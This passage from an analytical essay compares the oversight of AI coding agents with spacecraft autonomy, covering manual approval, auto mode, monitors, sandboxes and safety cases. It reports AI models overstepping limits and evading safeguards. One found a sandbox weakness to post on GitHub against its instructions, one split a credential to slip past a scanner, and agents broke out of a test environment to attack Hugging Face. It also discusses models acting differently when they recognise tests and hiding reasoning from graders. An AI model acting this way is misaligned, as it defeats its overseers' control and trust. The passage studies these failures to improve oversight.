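Manual approval turned out to be a weak safeguard anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command, although they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. Most commands are harmless, so the 97 per cent proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced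 by the text of a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that reviews each action in place of the user. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Having a person review the commands auto mode let through would have added little, since testers refused only six of those 116. Testers might have done better with fewer requests to read, since they refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

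In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In real use, 6.3 per cent of the manual-approval sessions that its safety systems had flagged contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto-mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

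If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. EO-1 seems to have had no such written rule. Claude Code's rule returns decisions to the people who did badly in the experiment, though someone who has just seen a run of blocked actions may read the next request more carefully.

### A pause and a limited return

In a fuller example, OpenAI tried, withdrew and then brought back a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when some OpenAI employees used the model under monitoring.

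In one case, OpenAI had the model enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was working in a sandbox, an environment that blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry on GitHub.

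In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole credential.

OpenAI paused access to the model and then took these steps:

1. It turned the failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, which its models had been worse at.
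3. It added a monitor that follows the whole session, where earlier controls had judged one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.
4. It replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards in place.
5. It restored limited access and continued monitoring.

In the replays, the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no figure. OpenAI rated all the missed ones low severity. One was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop in its part of a computing cluster. It did no damage only because it timed out, so rating it low severity makes the safeguards look somewhat better than they were.

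OpenAI added a layer of checks before restoring access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. EO-1's team, by contrast, sometimes responded to a fault by removing a check. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Patches remove only the failures people have seen. CASPER, for example, mishandled overlapping observations again four months after its engineers had patched a similar fault. The objection applies more to OpenAI's new tests than to its monitor, which can catch new kinds of failure.

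### Limits that an agent can search for gaps

EO-1's fault protection had to withstand CASPER's mistakes, but CASPER never looked for a way around it, the way OpenAI's model did with its sandbox. A barrier as independent as EO-1's fault protection may still fail against a program that keeps trying to get past it. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding a gap, an agent that makes one attempt gets out 1 time in 100, but an agent that makes 300 different attempts gets out about 95 times in 100.

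A worse failure became public in the same month as OpenAI's post. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now aims to train its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and tests that isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. But according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a mistake in the network's settings, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

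Claude Code users can choose between two barriers, a sandbox and auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Auto mode takes less work, but it has to classify actions as dangerous or not, and it can be wrong. EO-1's rule that the instrument covers must be closed during a turn required no such classification. When Apollo Research tested auto mode with invented attacks, it missed 12 per cent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary use, so the 7 per cent isn't an estimate for real sessions.

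### New versions and unfamiliar tasks

New releases weaken the evidence from using earlier versions. This was also true of ASE, but agents change faster than ASE did. When Anthropic published a comparison of its product with OpenAI's in August 2026, the tests were about three weeks old, and Anthropic acknowledged that a newer version of OpenAI's software might already give different results.

A new model's behaviour can also show that people misread the old record. Earlier OpenAI models stayed inside the sandbox because they stopped trying, but this looked like evidence that the sandbox was secure. A more persistent model later found the weakness. Similarly, Ariane 4's flights gave no evidence about speeds that the rocket never reached. The steady growth in long runs suggests that users' trust passes smoothly from one Claude release to the next. If so, some of that trust is based on the behaviour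 of models they no longer use.

Agents' tasks also vary more than AutoNav's. AutoNav always had the same job, and its engineers could describe new ground by slope and roughness. Nobody has an equivalent scale for the work people give a general agent, and a list of hazards would be unlikely to include a conflict between a user's instructions and a contest's rules. The problem is smaller when a company uses an agent for one repeated job. Adobe, for instance, uses auto mode for agents that build and check pricing pages for its website, and engineers review the finished work. A record of a few thousand such pages would be decent evidence of how well the agent would do on the next one, at least until the model changed.

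### Errors that reach other people

Many of a coding agent's mistakes are easy to recover from. If it overwrites a scratch file, the user can restore the file or do without it. But nobody can take back leaked information once others have seen it. OpenAI quickly closed the entry its model had posted on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries, several of which set new records. That disclosure did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back a customer's data either if the model had published it.

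Agents can also do a lot of damage quickly. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

An agent's errors may harm people who never agreed to a trial, whereas ASE's errors lost pictures. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes about a dozen incidents of unwanted behaviour by OpenAI's systems, including attacks or attempted attacks on outside organisations and US government websites. It also reports that two employees had warned about poor monitoring months earlier, and that executives told them the tests had to proceed quickly. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously. The risk to outsiders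 meets one of the main conditions for requiring approval in advance, at least when agents have tools that can reach the internet.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

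If a model can recognise tests, they can greatly understate how often it breaks a rule. Suppose it breaks the rule in one real task in 100, never breaks it when it recognises a test, and recognises 90 per cent of tests. In 3,000 tests it would break the rule about three times, so testers would estimate a rate of one in 1,000, ten times too low. If it recognised every test, 3,000 clean results would seem to put the rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Running 30,000 tests would increase the error, because the apparent limit would fall to one in 10,000 while the true rate stayed at one in 100.

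AutoNav could not adjust its behavior to being tested. It calculated a path from pictures of the ground, the rover's position and its settings, and nothing in the calculation represented whether people were testing it. Tests on Earth could still mislead engineers because a testbed differed from the spacecraft, but those differences did not tend to make the software look safer than it was, whereas a model that behaves better in tests does look safer than it is. EO-1's testbed, for example, hid some faults but also raised a false alarm.

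Shadow operation has an added difficulty, because an agent may notice that its actions have no effect. If it sends a message and then finds no trace of it, that is a clue that it is in a trial. Testers can invent a reply, but they then have to keep the whole simulation consistent for as long as the agent runs, perhaps for days.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring agents permanently, so that the agents are used under the same conditions in which they were observed. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work. The guidelines advise against showing this reasoning to the automatic graders that reward a model in training, since the model might learn to leave out incriminating steps. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a drop in how well people could monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models. Korbak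 had worked to identify the cause.

### What agents make easier

In other respects, agents are much better suited than spacecraft to learning from use. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over roughly six months, whereas ASE took about 67,000 pictures in more than 12 years. If a particular kind of disaster had happened in none of the Claude Code sessions, and the software had stayed the same, its rate would be below about one in 130,000 sessions. Several models were in use over the period, so no single version accounts for all the sessions, but even a tenth of them would be far more than a rover can provide.

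Developers can also copy an agent into many test settings. EO-1's team had three realistic testbeds and could rarely reproduce a fault that had occurred in orbit. OpenAI could rebuild the situations in which its model had misbehaved and run them again, although the model didn't always repeat the same action. However, repeated runs aren't always independent evidence. Trajectory Labs tested Claude with 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, and ran each one ten times. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs are treated as independent, the attack success rate is below 0.4 per cent. But if the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials and the limit is about 4 per cent. Both figures apply only to attacks like those tested.

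OpenAI has a control that can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, while EO-1's operators might have had to wait hours for their next contact with the spacecraft. The control doesn't depend on each research project's own software. But someone has to notice the problem first. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent can do a great deal in an hour, and restoring an older model doesn't recover data that has already leaked.

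When testers had to approve commands manually, they let most of the dangerous ones through, which also strengthens the case for trying agents in use. For routine work in a well-isolated environment, where mistakes are reversible, widening an agent's authority step by step is at least as defensible as it was on EO-1. For agents that can reach other people's systems, the number of trials and the speed of the off switch are much weaker reasons to widen authority, because even one escape may be unacceptable.

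### Approval before training continues

Experience has led OpenAI toward more approval in advance. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field, but required them during development only if a model reached the more extreme "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

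Ideally these documents would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI presents safety cases as a goal it is working toward, because new abilities can make a model harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the review would work. A second staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a flaw in the sandbox, the company begins pausing every affected run.

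Unlike one-time certification, this approval lapses when its assumptions fail. It must, because training keeps changing the model, leaving no fixed version to approve. The argument must therefore rest largely on containment and monitoring, which the team can examine before the run starts. OpenAI also gathers evidence in stages. In August it held back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones. This was a sensible precaution, though a larger model may do things that the smaller ones never did.

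The reviewers work for the company whose run they may have to stop, so their veto is of little use if they, or the staff who inform them, fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including one who had helped lead its safety-case programme. Korbak and colleagues argue in their open letter that the dismissals have made others afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts.

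Outside review could help. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research. Apollo's staff will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitors would detect it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they won't have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

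By November, OpenAI was combining both approaches. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposes that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed threshold of capability. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. Perplexity also doesn't measure which tools a model may use or whose computers it can reach, so people would still have to set the agent's envelope separately.
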